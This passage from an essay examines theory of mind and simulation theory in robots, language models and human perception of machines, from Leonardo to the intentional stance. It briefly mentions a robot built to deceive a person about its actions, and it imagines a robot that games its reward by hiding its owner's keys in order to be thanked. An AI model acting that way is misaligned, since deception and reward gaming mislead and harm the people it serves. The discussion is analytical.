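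The remaining participants mostly pointed to the right place, gestured that the snacks had changed places, or did nothing. Breazeal and colleagues had expected people to do better than the robot and were surprised at how many found the tasks difficult.

The comparison favours Leonardo, though. Several participants said they had trouble remembering where the snacks were and who believed what, a difficulty a computer avoids by storing the information in two lists. Ten motion-capture cameras followed reflective markers on the objects and on the actors' gloves and headbands, so Leonardo didn't have to recognise a packet of cookies by sight. Its designers had also given it descriptions of the relevant tasks.

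A second set of tests examined learning. A teacher put pegs into the holes of several blocks, while a barrier hid a blue block from her but not from the learner. A learner who ignores her point of view might conclude that the rule is to fill every block except blue ones, while one who considers what she can see might conclude that the rule is to fill every block. Of 20 people who watched a teacher in person, six gave a rule that took her view into account and one gave a rule that ignored it. Of 21 who saw only pictures of the finished blocks, one took her view into account and 12 ignored it. The rest in both groups gave other rules.

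A simulated version of the robot Leonardo learned to fill all the blocks when it could take the teacher's perspective, and to leave out the blue one when the researchers switched this ability off. In all four learning tasks, it chose the rule most popular among people in the matching condition. But in the task with the hidden block, most people who watched the teacher gave rules other than the most popular one, often based on the number or arrangement of the blocks, which Leonardo could not represent. So its agreement with the most popular answer is weaker evidence that it reasons as people do than it first appears.

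Leonardo passes the reuse test better than most of Winfield's robots. It has only one set of task descriptions, which it uses both to act and to interpret people, so if engineers changed them, they would change both. Some of its knowledge is specifically about people, such as the cone that represents what a person can see. But this knowledge only determines the inputs to the simulation, and a person simulating someone else also has to know which way they are facing.

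Leonardo's dependence on its own tasks is also a weakness. It can recognise that the woman is looking for her keys only if it has a description of that task that resembles what she does. If she has come back to check that the oven is off, and Leonardo has no such task, it will either explain her actions some other way or fail to explain them. Breazeal and colleagues cite the objection that earlier programs assumed the observer and the person observed shared a library of recipes for action. Unlike many of those programs, Leonardo can represent a person's mistaken beliefs, but it still relied on a shared library in these tests.

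In *Theory of Whose Mind?*, Elmadagli and Renoux (2026) criticize researchers for treating a few false-belief tasks as the standard measure of understanding others. They cite evidence that when autistic people's scores on these tasks improve, parents and teachers do not rate them as better adjusted socially. If a higher score doesn't predict how well a person gets on socially, we have even less reason to expect it to do so for a robot that encounters only boxes and snacks.

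Elmadagli and Renoux recommend that social robotics abandon the concept of theory of mind because it defines understanding by what autistic people supposedly lack. That is a good reason to stop treating one style of social life as the standard. But even without the concept, a robot that helps people will sometimes need to know that somebody is looking for something in the wrong box.

They also found that most research on robots with a theory of mind ignores the difference between theory and simulation. Gordon was more hopeful. According to The Brains Blog, he thought simulation theory was probably the dominant architecture for social robots. Both could be right about different groups of researchers, but we can't assume that a robot simulates people just because its designers say it has a theory of mind.

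### An agent that starts from a copy of itself

Winfield's robots and Leonardo relied on prior information about which things around them were agents. *Artificial Empathy* (Kuhn, Pang and Chauhan, 2026) proposes that a system can find agents without this information by checking which parts of its surroundings it can predict with a variation of its own way of making decisions. A model of wanting should be little help in predicting an apple's fall from a table, because the apple does not want to fall.

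First, an agent learned to play a simple game on a grid of 15 by 15 cells. It received a reward of 1 for each of three food items it collected and lost 0.01 for every step. Its neural networks included one that inferred the state of the world from the agent's observations, one that predicted how each action would change that state, and one that estimated how valuable each state was. A second agent, the "expert", learned a different game, in which it had to reach the lower-left edge.

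The artificial empathy system started with a copy of the food-collecting agent's networks and watched the expert play. Nobody told it what the expert's actions or rewards were. It predicted the next state of the grid as if an agent were choosing the actions:

*p*(next state) = Σ *P*(*a*) × *q*(next state, given the current state and action *a*).

The sum covers all possible actions. *P*(*a*), the probability that the agent takes action *a*, depends on the value the copied network assigns to the results. The other factor, *q*, is the probability that this action leads to the given next state.

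Suppose the copy assigns a probability of 0.7 to the expert moving up and 0.3 to the expert moving down, and each move always leads to the neighbouring cell. The prediction is 0.7 for the cell above and 0.3 for the cell below. If the expert keeps moving down, training adjusts the networks until they assign higher values to the lower cells. Kuhn and colleagues also penalised the system when its networks differed greatly from the originals and when it spread its predictions evenly over all the actions.

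To make the task harder, they added a decoy that moved at random. The system then used what it had learned to play the expert's game. After 35 episodes, its average performance over five runs was far better than a random walk and close to the expert's. They conclude that it had implicitly distinguished the agent from the decoy.

We don't yet know how much starting from an agent like the expert helped the system. Kuhn and colleagues compared the system with a random walk and with the expert, but not with the same system starting from untrained networks. If the untrained version learned equally well, the copied networks would have contributed little, and the experiment would not support the idea that one's own decision-making helps to interpret others. The researchers say they chose a structurally similar agent as the starting point and have not tested how well the method works as the two agents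 become less alike. The experiment also had only one real agent to detect, in a world where everything was visible.

The system only partly passes the reuse test. It starts from a decision process that an agent used, but then retrains a copy to fit someone else. If engineers later changed the food-collecting agent, the copy's predictions would stay the same. The system is more like a mind Heal imagined, with one mechanism for its own decisions and a similar one for other people's, than like Goldman's simulator. But it can learn values different from those it started with, which a fixed planner given pretend beliefs could not.

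The word "empathy" suggests more than prediction, which is all the present system does. Kuhn and colleagues hope that a later system will combine its own policy with those of the agents around it, so that it would tend to care for them. Knowing what someone wants can help an agent deceive them as well as help them. Winfield mentions a robot by Jesse Gray and Cynthia Breazeal that simulated how a person would perceive its actions in order to deceive him about what it was doing.

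### Language models and Sally's toy

Leonardo used cameras to track who could see what, but a language model usually has to work this out from a story. It may also have learned from many discussions of Sally and Anne, so we learn little from a correct answer to the familiar version about how the model reached it. Changing the story's details is more informative. In 2023, the psychologist Tomer Ullman gave GPT-3.5 a story about a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". When he described the bag as transparent, the model still answered that a person looking at it would believe it contained chocolate.

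GPT-3.5 is now an old model, so its mistake is not reliable evidence of what current models can do, but the method remains useful. A system that keeps track of what people can see should change its answer when the bag becomes transparent, but not when Sally gets a new name. Even a perfect score on such tests would not distinguish simulation from theory, since a system using a good theory of seeing and believing would give the same answers.

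SimToM, a prompting method from the same year, gets the model to do something closer to simulation. The model first picks out the events that a character in the story knows about, then receives only those events and answers the question. For Sally, it receives a story in which she puts a toy away and nobody moves it, so it only has to say where the toy is. Leonardo does much the same when it runs its own belief system on the things a person has seen. Both treat a question about someone's belief as a question about the world, as Gordon's simulator does.

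Researchers made Centaur (2025) by further training an existing language model on the choices people had made in psychology experiments, so that it would predict the next choice. Nobody has to ask Centaur to take a participant's perspective, because its training has already fitted it to what participants do. Accurate predictions would show that human choices contain patterns a network can learn, but not that the network reaches its predictions by the process people use to choose. Like Centaur, Kuhn and colleagues' system was, by the end of its training, a network that researchers had adjusted to fit somebody else.

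The reuse test is harder to apply to language models than to robots, because a language model uses the same weights for everything, including answers about Sally, recipes and weather reports. The test therefore has to show that the model uses the same way of deciding for itself and for others, not just the same network. Researchers could train a model to take fewer risks when it acts for itself, for example by allowing more time between trains when it books a journey. They could then ask it how late a particular traveller will leave for the station. If it predicted an earlier departure than it did before the training, that would suggest reuse. They would also have to check, perhaps by asking how often travellers miss their trains, that the training had not simply made the model write more about caution in general.

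Other researchers have tried to make such reuse more likely. Marc Carauleanu and others developed a method that trains language models to represent themselves and other people more similarly inside the network. Kuhn and colleagues, who describe the method, object that it rests mainly on intuition and requires researchers to identify correctly which internal patterns represent the model and which represent others. The overlap should also have a limit, because a system that could not separate what it knows from what Sally knows would wrongly predict that she will look where the toy is now.

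### Has any machine re-lived another's situation?

A few machines have simulated other minds on a small scale, in Goldman's sense of simulation. The imitating robot ran its own planner to find another robot's goal, and Leonardo ran its own belief and task systems on what a person had seen. Leonardo also completed Goldman's last step in a thin sense, since it recorded the resulting goal as the person's and kept pursuing its own goal of helping her. This counts as simulating a person unless simulation requires the same physical mechanism in both minds.

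Dautenhahn asked for more than a shared process. In her account, the onlooker applies the experience of having been locked out to the woman's situation. Winfield says that his robots neither have emotional states nor model them. Incao, Mazzola and colleagues, who study how engineers have tried to implement experience in robots, think that robots are still far from understanding people's intentions, emotions and feelings on their own.

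The nearest thing to biographic reconstruction is Winfield's thought experiment about two robots of the same type. One robot describes in words an action it has simulated or performed, such as turning left and hitting a wall. The other converts the description back into an action and runs it in its own simulator, which Winfield describes as "imagining" the first robot's story. If a robot also kept a record of its past, it could answer an elderly owner who asked why it had just turned left, or what it would do if she fell.

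Such robots would be useful, and each would use its own machinery to follow the other's story. But the story would contain only positions, actions and outcomes. The listening robot would learn that the first had hit a wall, but not what that was like, if it was like anything. Neither robot would need a past of its own to follow the story, since a new robot could run it equally well. A biography matters in Dautenhahn's sense only if the listener's own experiences change what it understands.

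That suggests an experiment modelled on the evidence about disgust in people with Huntington's disease. An engineer could build a robot that regulates its own temperature and learns from its own overheating to recognise when another robot is about to overheat, then disable its temperature regulation while leaving its sensors and memory intact. If the robot became worse at recognising when others were about to overheat, it would have been using its own bodily regulation to understand them. None of the systems from Winfield's robots to Centaur has been tested this way, and none has the kind of bodily state the test requires.

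Even a positive result would support only the functional half of Dautenhahn's first mechanism. It would show that the robot's response to its own overheating helped it to recognise another's. The robot's skill at helping others would not show whether that response involved feeling, which is the question that divided Fuchs from the functionalists.

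## Do people understand machines by simulating them?

When a household robot leaves the kitchen, a woman at the front door may expect it to bring her keys because that is what she would do in its place. She may instead rely on what she has learned about robots, or simply see from its movements that it is coming towards her. All three methods could give her the same expectation, so a correct expectation doesn't show which one she used.

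### Four questions that studies confuse

Thellman and Ziemke (2019) argue in *The Intentional Stance Toward Robots* that researchers conflate four questions. Suppose a woman says that a robot wants to recharge. We can ask whether the robot really has wants, whether she thinks it does, which mental states she ascribes to it when she describes its behaviour, and whether ascribing them helps her predict where it will go. She might correctly predict that it will go to its dock and still deny that a robot can want anything. Similarly, people understand that Donald Duck is angry at the chipmunks for stealing his popcorn without believing that a drawing can be angry.

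According to Thellman and Ziemke, researchers had often used evidence about one of these questions to answer another. One team had influenced whether participants believed their opponent had intentions, and took this as evidence of whether participants treated the opponent as if it did. Very few studies had measured whether ascribing mental states to robots improved people's predictions.

Datteri doubts that we can separate what someone believes about a robot's mind from the mental states she ascribes to it. On his analysis, to ascribe a desire to a robot is to believe that it has that desire, and saying "it wants to recharge" is not enough. Someone who says this may think that the robot really has desires, that it has none, or that talk about its desires describes something non-mental inside it. She may treat the desires as part of a story, or have no opinion. She may also talk about them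 only to predict what the robot will do, which Datteri counts as a decision about method, not a belief.

If Datteri is right, it matters which kind of simulation people use. On Goldman's account, a simulator ends by judging that the other is in a certain mental state, so someone who simulated a robot this way would have to believe it had a mental state. Gordon's account only requires her to imagine being the robot and see what she would do next. A person could therefore use Gordon's method on a machine she thought had no mind, and a questionnaire about her beliefs would not reveal that she had done so.

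### Moving an arm while watching a robot

Some simulation theorists hold that watching an action automatically engages the systems we use to perform it. If so, watching one movement should make it harder to perform a different one. Kilner, Paulignan and Blakemore (2003), in *An interference effect of observed biological movement on action*, tested this by having people move an arm while they watched a human or robotic arm move in the same direction or at right angles to their own. Participants' movements became less steady when they watched a person's arm move at right angles, but not when they watched a robotic arm do the same.

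The robotic arm differed from a human arm in several ways at once, so the result does not show that people simulate other people but not machines. According to *Motor interference between humans and humanoid robots*, the arm moved at a constant speed, whereas a human arm speeds up and slows down smoothly. *Embodied artificial agents for understanding human social cognition* (Wykowska, Chaminade and Cheng, 2016) reviews research that used a humanoid robot instead. The robot did interfere with people's movements, though less than a person did, and the effect disappeared when a cloth hid the robot's body.

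Later experiments varied movement and appearance separately. *Motor Contagion during Human-Human and Human-Robot Interaction* used a humanoid robot that either slowed down as soon as it reached its top speed, as people do, or held that speed for at least a second. Participants did not adjust their own speed to match the robot's when it held its top speed. In *Interactor's body shape does not affect visuo-motor interference effects during motor coordination*, people coordinated their reaching with an agent that always moved as a real person had, but did not always have a human-like body. The shape of its body did not affect how much its movements interfered with theirs. *Moving Just Like You* (Kupferberg, Huber and colleagues, 2012) concludes that interference depends on how similarly the agent and the observer can move.

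So how a machine moves seems to matter more than how human it looks, although the cloth experiment suggests that seeing a body sometimes matters too. We would expect roughly this if people used their own motor systems to follow what they see, since they can reproduce a movement only if it resembles one of their own.

It is less clear that simulating a machine helps people understand it. Anyone watching an industrial arm move steadily up and down can predict where it will be a second later. If watching the arm does not interfere with people's own movements, they can predict it without the simulation that interference is supposed to reveal. Romero, Coey and colleagues (2012), in *Movement Coordination or Movement Interference*, tested a rival explanation, that people making a rhythmic movement tend to synchronize with other rhythms. Their participants watched a moving stimulus on a computer,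 and the interference varied with how closely they followed it with their eyes. If this tendency also explains the earlier results, we can learn little from them about other minds.

### What participants believe about a robot

Wykowska and colleagues also review experiments in which a face looks left or right before a target appears on one side. People respond faster when the target appears where the face is looking. This effect is smaller with a robot's face, but in one series of experiments it depended on what participants believed. The robot's gaze had as large an effect as a human's when researchers said that a person controlled the robot, and the effect of the human face shrank to the robot's level when they said that it was a mannequin's.

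Belief did not affect hand movements in the same way. People take longer to open a hand while they watch another hand close, and the delay is greater with a human hand than with a robotic claw. Telling participants that a robot controlled the human hand did not change the delay.

A simulation theorist can explain both results, since people may mirror movements automatically but adopt the viewpoint only of something they think can see. But a theory theorist can explain the gaze result more simply. People know that mannequins can't see, so they have less reason to look where one is facing.

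*Human-like interactions prompt people to take a robot's perspective* describes a more direct test of whether people adopt a robot's viewpoint. Participants met two robots, one of which interacted with them more. They then said whether a digit was normal or mirror-reversed while both robots looked at it. The digit was sometimes the right way up for the participant and sometimes for one of the robots. The researchers expected quicker or more accurate answers when it was the right way up for the more interactive robot. They instead found a bigger gap between response times for normal and mirrored digits, which they regarded as partial support. Participants did not have to predict what either robot would do, so even full support would not have shown that taking a robot's viewpoint helps people understand it.

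### Playing against a man, two robots and a computer

In *Can Machines Think?* (2008), Krach, Hegel and colleagues had 20 men play a version of the prisoner's dilemma in a brain scanner. In each round, both players chose whether to cooperate or defect. Each got 20 points if both cooperated and none if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 20 and the other player got 10. In the classic dilemma, a player always scores more by defecting. Here defecting never earned more points, but the men were told to beat their opponents as well as to reach a high score.

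Participants thought they were playing against a computer, a pair of Lego arms that pressed buttons, a humanoid robot that looked like a five-year-old child, and a man, but a random sequence determined every opponent's choices. Activity in the right temporo-parietal junction and the medial frontal cortex, two areas that researchers associate with thinking about other minds, rose steadily from the computer to the man. Participants also reported having more fun against the more human-like opponents and rated them as more intelligent. But they defected in about 60% of rounds whoever the opponent was.

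Krach and colleagues suggest that participants found it easier to put themselves in the position of a more human-like opponent. This fits simulation theory, but the same brain areas might also become active when someone applies a theory of minds, and most people have more theory to apply to a person than to a computer. Participants' greater enjoyment of playing against more human-like opponents could also have contributed to the activity.

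The result also seems surprising given Tamir and Mitchell's finding that medial prefrontal activity was greater for strangers who seemed less like the participant, which Gordon took as evidence that people start from themselves and adjust. A robot should need more adjustment than a man, yet Krach's participants showed less activity when they played against a robot. Both findings could be right if people adjust only for opponents they already treat as having minds. But then greater activity could mean either that someone is simulating more readily or that she is correcting more, so we can't use it as a simple measure of simulation.

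Because the opponents chose at random, thinking about their minds could not help anyone predict them. One participant complained during the briefing that the child-like robot "always knows what I am playing", though it did not. A person could make this mistake by imagining himself as a clever opponent, or simply by believing that robots are clever.

Other games have shown a sharper division between people and machines. Wykowska and colleagues describe rock-paper-scissors games in which a medial prefrontal area was more active when participants thought they were playing a person, but responded no more to a humanoid robot than to a random number generator. They also report that areas associated with the intentional stance did not respond to artificial opponents in the prisoner's dilemma. Krach's results show a more gradual difference. Even playing the computer produced more activity in the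 right temporo-parietal region than pressing buttons alone, and the researchers detected some medial prefrontal activity when they lowered their statistical threshold.

*The role of social cognition in decision making* describes earlier games in which participants believed they were playing either a person or a computer, although the play was identical. Any difference in brain activity must then have come from their beliefs about the opponent. *Going Beyond the “Synthetic Method”* draws the same conclusion about the games with robots. The experiments are therefore good evidence that people think differently about an opponent they believe is human, but much weaker evidence about what someone would do after living with a robot for a year and learning how it behaves.

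### What people say about robots

The circles and triangles in Heider and Simmel's film had no faces or limbs, yet viewers ascribed motives to them. Perhaps people apply the same scheme to anything that moves like an agent, whatever it looks like. Some brain research suggests that bodies matter more than that would imply. In one experiment, people watched mouth movements by humans, monkeys and dogs, and the brain areas involved responded less when the animal's body was less like a human's.

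*Folk-Psychological Interpretation of Human vs. Humanoid Robot Behavior* (Thellman, Silvervarg and Ziemke, 2017) mentions both possibilities and compares how people interpret the same behaviour in a human and a robot. Ninety university students saw eight pictures of a character called Ellis in a kitchen, with captions such as "Ellis mops the floor". Ellis was a woman for 47 of the students and a humanoid robot for the other 43. On a scale from 1 to 7 for how intentional the behaviour was, the average rating was 4.14 for the woman and 4.16 for the robot. The two groups also gave similar ratings to most of the possible causes of the behaviour.

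However, the captions supplied some of the interpretation. Anyone who reads that Ellis "lies about having cooked the dinner" knows that Ellis meant to deceive someone, whether the picture shows a woman or a robot. The students also had no movement to interpret and nothing to predict, so the close agreement between the two groups does not show how they would understand a robot in their own kitchen.

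A few differences between the groups may be more informative. When Ellis broke a glass, students rated "a conscious goal" as a plausible cause at 2.5 on average if Ellis was the robot, but only 1.6 if Ellis was the woman. If they had imagined themselves in Ellis's place, they would presumably have seen an accident in both cases. They may instead have relied on a theory about robots, that a robot does what someone programmed it to do. This is weak evidence, since both ratings were low and Thellman and colleagues warn against relying on individual questionnaire items.

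People ascribe some kinds of mental states to robots more readily than others. Thellman and Ziemke report that in a 2007 study by Gray, Gray and Wegner, people credited robots with planning and memory but not with fear or pleasure. Sytsma and Machery found a different division in 2010, when their participants were willing to say that a robot saw red but not that it felt pain or anger. When people in another study could say either that a robot "knew" where a box was or that it had "identified" the location, they preferred the second, non-mental description. Some people who have described a robot's behaviour in mental terms deny that it has a mind when asked directly.

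People are less willing to say that a robot feels pain than that it sees red. If they simply projected their own experience onto robots, they should be equally willing to say both. Theory theorists can explain the difference by what people believe about machines. Simulation theorists can answer that people leave some of their own states, such as toothache, out of a simulation. Both explanations fit the results, so surveys of this kind do not show which theory is right.

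Larghi and Datteri, in *Mentalistic stances towards AI systems*, suggest that people sometimes understand machines in a way that has little to do with beliefs and desires. In their example, John asks a smart speaker for Rihanna's "Umbrella" and it plays Bob Dylan's "Visions of Johanna". He might think the speaker believed he wanted the Dylan song. Or he might think it turned his voice into the wrong text, or got the text right but searched for the wrong song. Larghi and Datteri count these last two explanations as ascribing a kind of mind to the speaker, because they involve representations of what John said.

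They offer no data on how often people think like this. But if John does, he is not simulating the speaker in any ordinary sense. He has never turned a sound file into text, so he can't find out what happened by imagining doing so. He needs some knowledge of how such devices work, though he may have picked it up without studying them. He could also use both methods, imagining what a helpful person would play and thinking about speech recognition only when the speaker plays the wrong thing.

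### Errors of projection

Simulation theory, theory theory and interaction theory can all explain why people respond to a robot as they would to a person. The mistakes people make about robots are more useful for deciding between the theories, because each theory can predict different mistakes.

Thellman and Ziemke imagine someone crossing a busy street among three robots. One can detect things behind walls, another can't see through glass, and the third has senses like a human's. They speculate that people predict what such robots will do by starting from their own perspective and adjusting it, which should take effort and leave some errors. They also propose testing people's predictions with versions of the Sally-Anne false-belief task in which a robot takes Sally's place.

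Suppose the household robot can't see through glass, and its owner's keys are under a glass bowl. If she expects the robot to find them at once, she has treated it as if it sees what she sees. But she might have made this egocentric error by applying a rule that others can see whatever is in plain view, so the error is not enough to show that she simulated the robot.

Thellman and Ziemke mention evidence that people estimate what a robot knows partly from their assumptions about people, and that the robot's country of origin can affect these estimates. This is a kind of projection, since a robot does not learn about a country by growing up there. But it looks more like theory than simulation, because someone who has never been to a country can't work out what a robot from there would know by drawing on her own knowledge, though she may well believe that people generally know about the place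 they come from.

To tell simulation from theory, we need cases where the interpreter differs from what she believes people in general are like. Left-handed people, for example, know that most people are right-handed. Suppose we ask them which arm a two-armed robot will use to pick up keys lying directly in front of it. They will tend to say the left arm if they start from what they would do themselves, but they will say the right if they apply a generalisation about people. Someone who relied on perception alone could predict little until an arm began to move. This test resembles the reuse test for robots, except that here the planners already differ.

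### Where people expect a language model to succeed

Projection could affect which tasks people trust language models to do. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected about 19,000 examples, across 79 kinds of task, of how people generalise after seeing a model answer a question correctly or incorrectly. People's generalisations were regular enough for software to predict. Vafa and colleagues found that where mistakes have serious consequences, a more capable model can do worse on the questions people choose to give it.

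For example, suppose a weak model summarises 95% of letters correctly but adds up only 50% of invoices correctly. Its user soon notices a wrong total and gives it only letters, so it gets 95% of its work right. A stronger model gets 97% of letters and 80% of invoices right. The user sees it solve a difficult equation and trusts it with equal numbers of both, so it gets 88.5% of its work right. The stronger model is better at each task, but its success with the equation led the user to expect too much of it.

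Her expectation would be reasonable about a person, since most people who can solve difficult equations can also add up an invoice. But Vafa and colleagues' result does not establish that people expect models to have human patterns of ability, because the participants could be generalising from other software. Researchers could check this by showing two groups the same answers and telling only one group that a person wrote them. If both groups expected success on the same further questions, that would suggest that people apply a human pattern to models. They might still be getting that pattern from a theory of what people find difficult. Simulation would be the better explanation if each participant's expectations also followed what she found difficult herself. For example, someone good at algebra but bad at sums would be slower to trust the model with invoices.

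A language model can also encourage projection by giving reasons for what it does. In *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles*, Pafla, Larson and colleagues (2026) argue that when people explain what happens inside a language model, they often supply the concepts themselves and can then mistake them for the model's own. They also compare two imaginary systems that advise a clinic on which patients with chest pain need an urgent heart review. One gives 1 point for an abnormal heart tracing, 1 for a raised blood level of troponin and 0.5 for being over 65, and subtracts 1 if there is clearly another cause. It recommends a review at 2 points or more. A patient over 65 with an abnormal tracing has 1.5 points. A raised troponin result takes her to 2.5, and the doctor can see that this result changed the recommendation.

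The other system is a chatbot that discusses the same facts in the clinic's own language. When the doctor asks whether a normal troponin result would reverse its advice, it replies that this depends on the overall picture. She would find that answer natural from a colleague, and she could often work out what the colleague would recommend by considering the case herself. If she does the same with the chatbot, she will find out what she would recommend, which may not be what it recommends, so she could be confident and wrong, like the onlooker who misread the walk to the drawer.

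Researchers could test this by changing one fact in a case and asking doctors what the chatbot would now advise and what they would advise themselves. The doctors would make their predictions with and without seeing the chatbot's stated reasons. If reading the reasons moved the predictions closer to the doctors' own advice without making the predictions more accurate, the reasons would be leading doctors to project their own way of deciding onto the chatbot.

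## When is it right to attribute intentions to a machine?

People often explain what a machine does by saying what it is trying to do. Someone who accepts what phenomenologists say about the lifeworld may conclude that they are always wrong. The reasoning, which we can call the argument from exclusion, is short:

1. Only a participant in a lifeworld can have intentions.
2. No machine is a participant in a lifeworld.
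3. So anyone who attributes an intention to a machine is making a mistake.

A household robot belongs to the lifeworld as a thing that people use, so the second premise is plausible only if "participant" means a subject, someone for whom there is a world. The conclusion must also be restricted to people who attribute intentions literally, since a man who calls his car stubborn on a cold morning isn't mistaken. The main difficulty is in the first premise, because people use the word "intention" for several things.

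### Three meanings of "intention"

Suppose the robot is carrying the keys from the kitchen to the woman at the front door, and an onlooker says that it intends to give them to her. He may mean that the robot adjusts its behaviour to reach a goal. It goes round a chair that blocks the hall, follows her if she steps outside, and stops once she has the keys. The psychologist Fritz Heider called this pattern "equifinality", because different means lead to the same end. A ball rolling downhill also reaches the bottom from many starting points, but if it rolls into a ditch on the way, it stays there.

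He may instead mean that the robot intends to communicate in Grice's sense, for example by holding up the keys to tell her that she can stop searching. A robot could deliver keys without intending to affect what anyone thinks.

Or he may mean that the robot experiences wanting her to have the keys, just as she experiences wanting to catch her bus.

The table lists what different thinkers require for each. The entries on communication include Birhane and McGann's and Pinell's requirements for taking part in language at all.

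| Meaning of "intention" | Lived body? | Care? | Life? | Social membership? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A goal that organises behaviour | No (Dennett) | No (Dennett) | No (Dennett); yes, if the goal is to be the agent's own (Jaeger) | No (Dennett) |
| An intention to communicate | Yes (Birhane and McGann); not one of Grice's conditions | Yes, something to lose (Birhane and McGann); not one of Grice's conditions | Yes (Fuchs); not one of Grice's conditions | Yes (Pinell); only someone to address (Grice) |
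| A felt purpose | Yes (Fuchs); yes, but it need not be biological (Pae) | Yes (Fuchs) | Yes (Fuchs); no (Pae, functionalists) | Not for hunger, though shame and pride concern social situations (Fuchs) |

If a participant in a lifeworld is a subject, the first premise is true of felt purposes almost by definition. It is much less plausible for goals, since going round a chair doesn't obviously require experience. For communication, its truth depends on whether an agent could have the intentions Grice describes without experiencing anything. So even if the premise is true of felt purposes, that doesn't justify using it to deny that the robot has any goals.

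### Is the attribution a category mistake?

Fuchs calls it a category mistake to say that a robot perceives or understands. A category mistake is applying a term to the wrong kind of thing, such as asking how much Tuesday weighs. He extends this to intentions because he thinks intentionality necessarily involves conscious experience. A robotic lawnmower with a dying battery may seem to search in vain for its charging station, and its owner may feel sorry for it, but on his view the mower isn't trying to find anything.

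Fuchs makes a good case that talking about a machine as if it had intentions is risky. Someone who starts saying "it wants to help" for convenience may end up believing it. People who treat a machine this way usually know that they are doing so, but Fuchs thinks they lose sight of this as machines become more lifelike. He cites a study of 36,070 users of Woebot, a chatbot that helps people cope with depression and bereavement. The users had learned that Woebot was not a real person, yet they agreed with statements such as "I believe Woebot likes me" as often as patients do about human therapists.

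However, we don't ordinarily tie intentions so closely to experience. A woman in dreamless sleep still intends to catch the early bus tomorrow. Fuchs could answer that she has this intention only because she is a conscious being who will wake up, and that a robot would still have no intentions. But her plan can guide what she does even when she isn't thinking about it, as when she sets off early without reminding herself why. A robot might have a plan that guides it in this way.

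"Category mistake" also seems the wrong name for the error, if it is one. A category mistake is a claim like "Tuesday weighs two kilos", which is nonsense because nobody can say what would make it true. But Fuchs explains at length what a robot would need in order to feel. If he is right, the claim that today's robots want things is false but meaningful, and discoveries about robots could count for or against it.

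### If prediction works, is anything missing?

Dennett distinguishes three ways of predicting what something will do. We take the physical stance when we predict the robot's movements from the laws of physics and facts such as its battery charge. We take the design stance when we rely on what its engineers built it to do, such as return to its dock when someone presses a button. We take the intentional stance when we ask what it would do if it wanted the woman to have her keys and believed they were on the table. Dennett's example was a chess computer so complicated that even its designers could not predict its moves from its program. A player can still expect it to choose a good move, as she would of an intelligent human opponent.

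Suppose the robot has fetched the keys from the kitchen table every morning for a month. One neighbour has noted its route, while another thinks it wants to bring the woman her keys. One morning, the woman's partner moves the keys to a shelf while the robot watches. The first neighbour expects the robot to go to the table, and the second expects it to go to the shelf. If the second neighbour keeps being right about new situations like this, she has found a real pattern in the robot's behaviour that the first neighbour missed. Dennett thinks there is no further fact, beyond such a pattern, that would make the robot's belief and desire genuine.

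The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply for every possible conversation of a certain length. We could predict what it would say by treating it as an intelligent speaker, but Block argued that all the intelligence would belong to its programmers. He objected that the machine never works anything out, which is a problem whether or not it is conscious. Dennett can reply that there are too many possible conversations for anyone to build such a machine, so a machine that copes with new situations must work in some other way. Any robot we are likely to meet probably does. But then good predictions are evidence about how the robot works, which helps determine whether it has beliefs and goals.

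Stich also objected that the intentional stance assumes a rational agent, while people often pursue their intentions irrationally. A woman who looks in the same pocket for the fourth time still intends to find her keys.

The stance is also less useful when a machine is better at something than we are. In 2016, the program AlphaGo played the board game Go against the champion Lee Sedol. Commentators wondered whether its 37th move in the second game was a mistake, because human players would almost never have made it. They knew AlphaGo's goal was to win, but they couldn't predict the move from that, and they understood its purpose only afterwards.

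Papagni and Koeszegi, whom Fuchs cites for their criticism of Dennett's behaviourism, propose a pragmatic revision of the intentional stance. They keep it as a way of getting along with machines but don't infer from its success that machines really have intentions, so they prefer the term "seemingly intentional behaviour". In their view, people without technical training have no other workable way of dealing with complex machines in everyday social situations, and designers may encourage the stance as long as users know beforehand that they are dealing with a machine. Users should also be able to drop the stance when it no longer helps, for instance when a robot vacuum cleaner breaks down.

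This sensibly separates what helps a user from what is true of the machine, but the claim that there is no other way is too strong. The woman may simply have learned that the robot brings her keys when she pats her pockets, and she may not need to know more. Knowing what they are dealing with probably doesn't protect people from illusion, since Woebot's users had that information and many still felt that it liked them.

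### Intentions on loan from people

A shopping list is about milk and eggs only because people use those words to mean milk and eggs. John Searle and John Haugeland distinguished such borrowed meaning from the meaning that people's thoughts have in their own right. Searle held that computers have only the borrowed kind, which comes from the people who program and use them. On this view, the robot has no intentions of its own. Its engineers intended it to help people, and its owner intends to use it to get out of the house on time.

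The idea works well for words. If the robot's screen displays "keys on table", the message is about its owner's keys because of how English speakers use the words, whatever happens inside the robot. The idea works less well for goals that a machine has learned. Suppose engineers train the robot by rewarding it whenever its owner thanks it. She thanks it most when it finds her keys in the morning, so it learns to hide them at night. Neither she nor the engineers intended this, but assuming that the robot hides things in order to be thanked would help her predict whether it will hide her phone too. In an August 2026 incident report, METR similarly explained the conduct of AI agents by ascribing a motive to them.

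Searle could answer that thanks mean nothing to the robot. That may well be true, but thanks can still be the goal that organises its behaviour. Dennett objected more generally that human purposes are borrowed too, because natural selection shaped us to spread our genes. The comparison isn't exact, since natural selection has no purposes itself. But a mother's love for her children is still her own even though it comes partly from how her ancestors evolved, so a goal can be an agent's own even if it came from something else.

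### Characters, puppets and companions

Readers say that Anna Karenina is unhappy although she never existed. Schmetkamp (2020), in *Understanding A.I.*, argues that people can empathise with robots, which she compares with such fictional characters. Neither really has emotions, but each can express them, and we can imagine the world from its perspective. She acknowledges that Anna can't object to what readers attribute to her, whereas a hospital robot can object when a patient refuses his medicine. She also thinks that a robot has a perspective on the world, although a much poorer one than a person's, because it perceives and evaluates its surroundings and acts on the results.

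Fuchs replies that the two cases are opposites. If Anna were real, she would have the feelings we imagine, so we could empathise with them. The robot is already real, but it has no feelings for us to share.

This is a good reply about feelings, but not about goals. Tolstoy decided what Anna wants, and if he left something open, there is nothing more to find out. But if two people disagree about whether the robot is taking the keys to the woman or to the front door, they can ask her to go upstairs and see whether the robot follows her. A claim about the robot's goal is therefore much less like fiction than a claim that it is happy to help. Schmetkamp uses "perspective" for both what a robot registers and something like its experience, and her argument supports the first sense better than the second.

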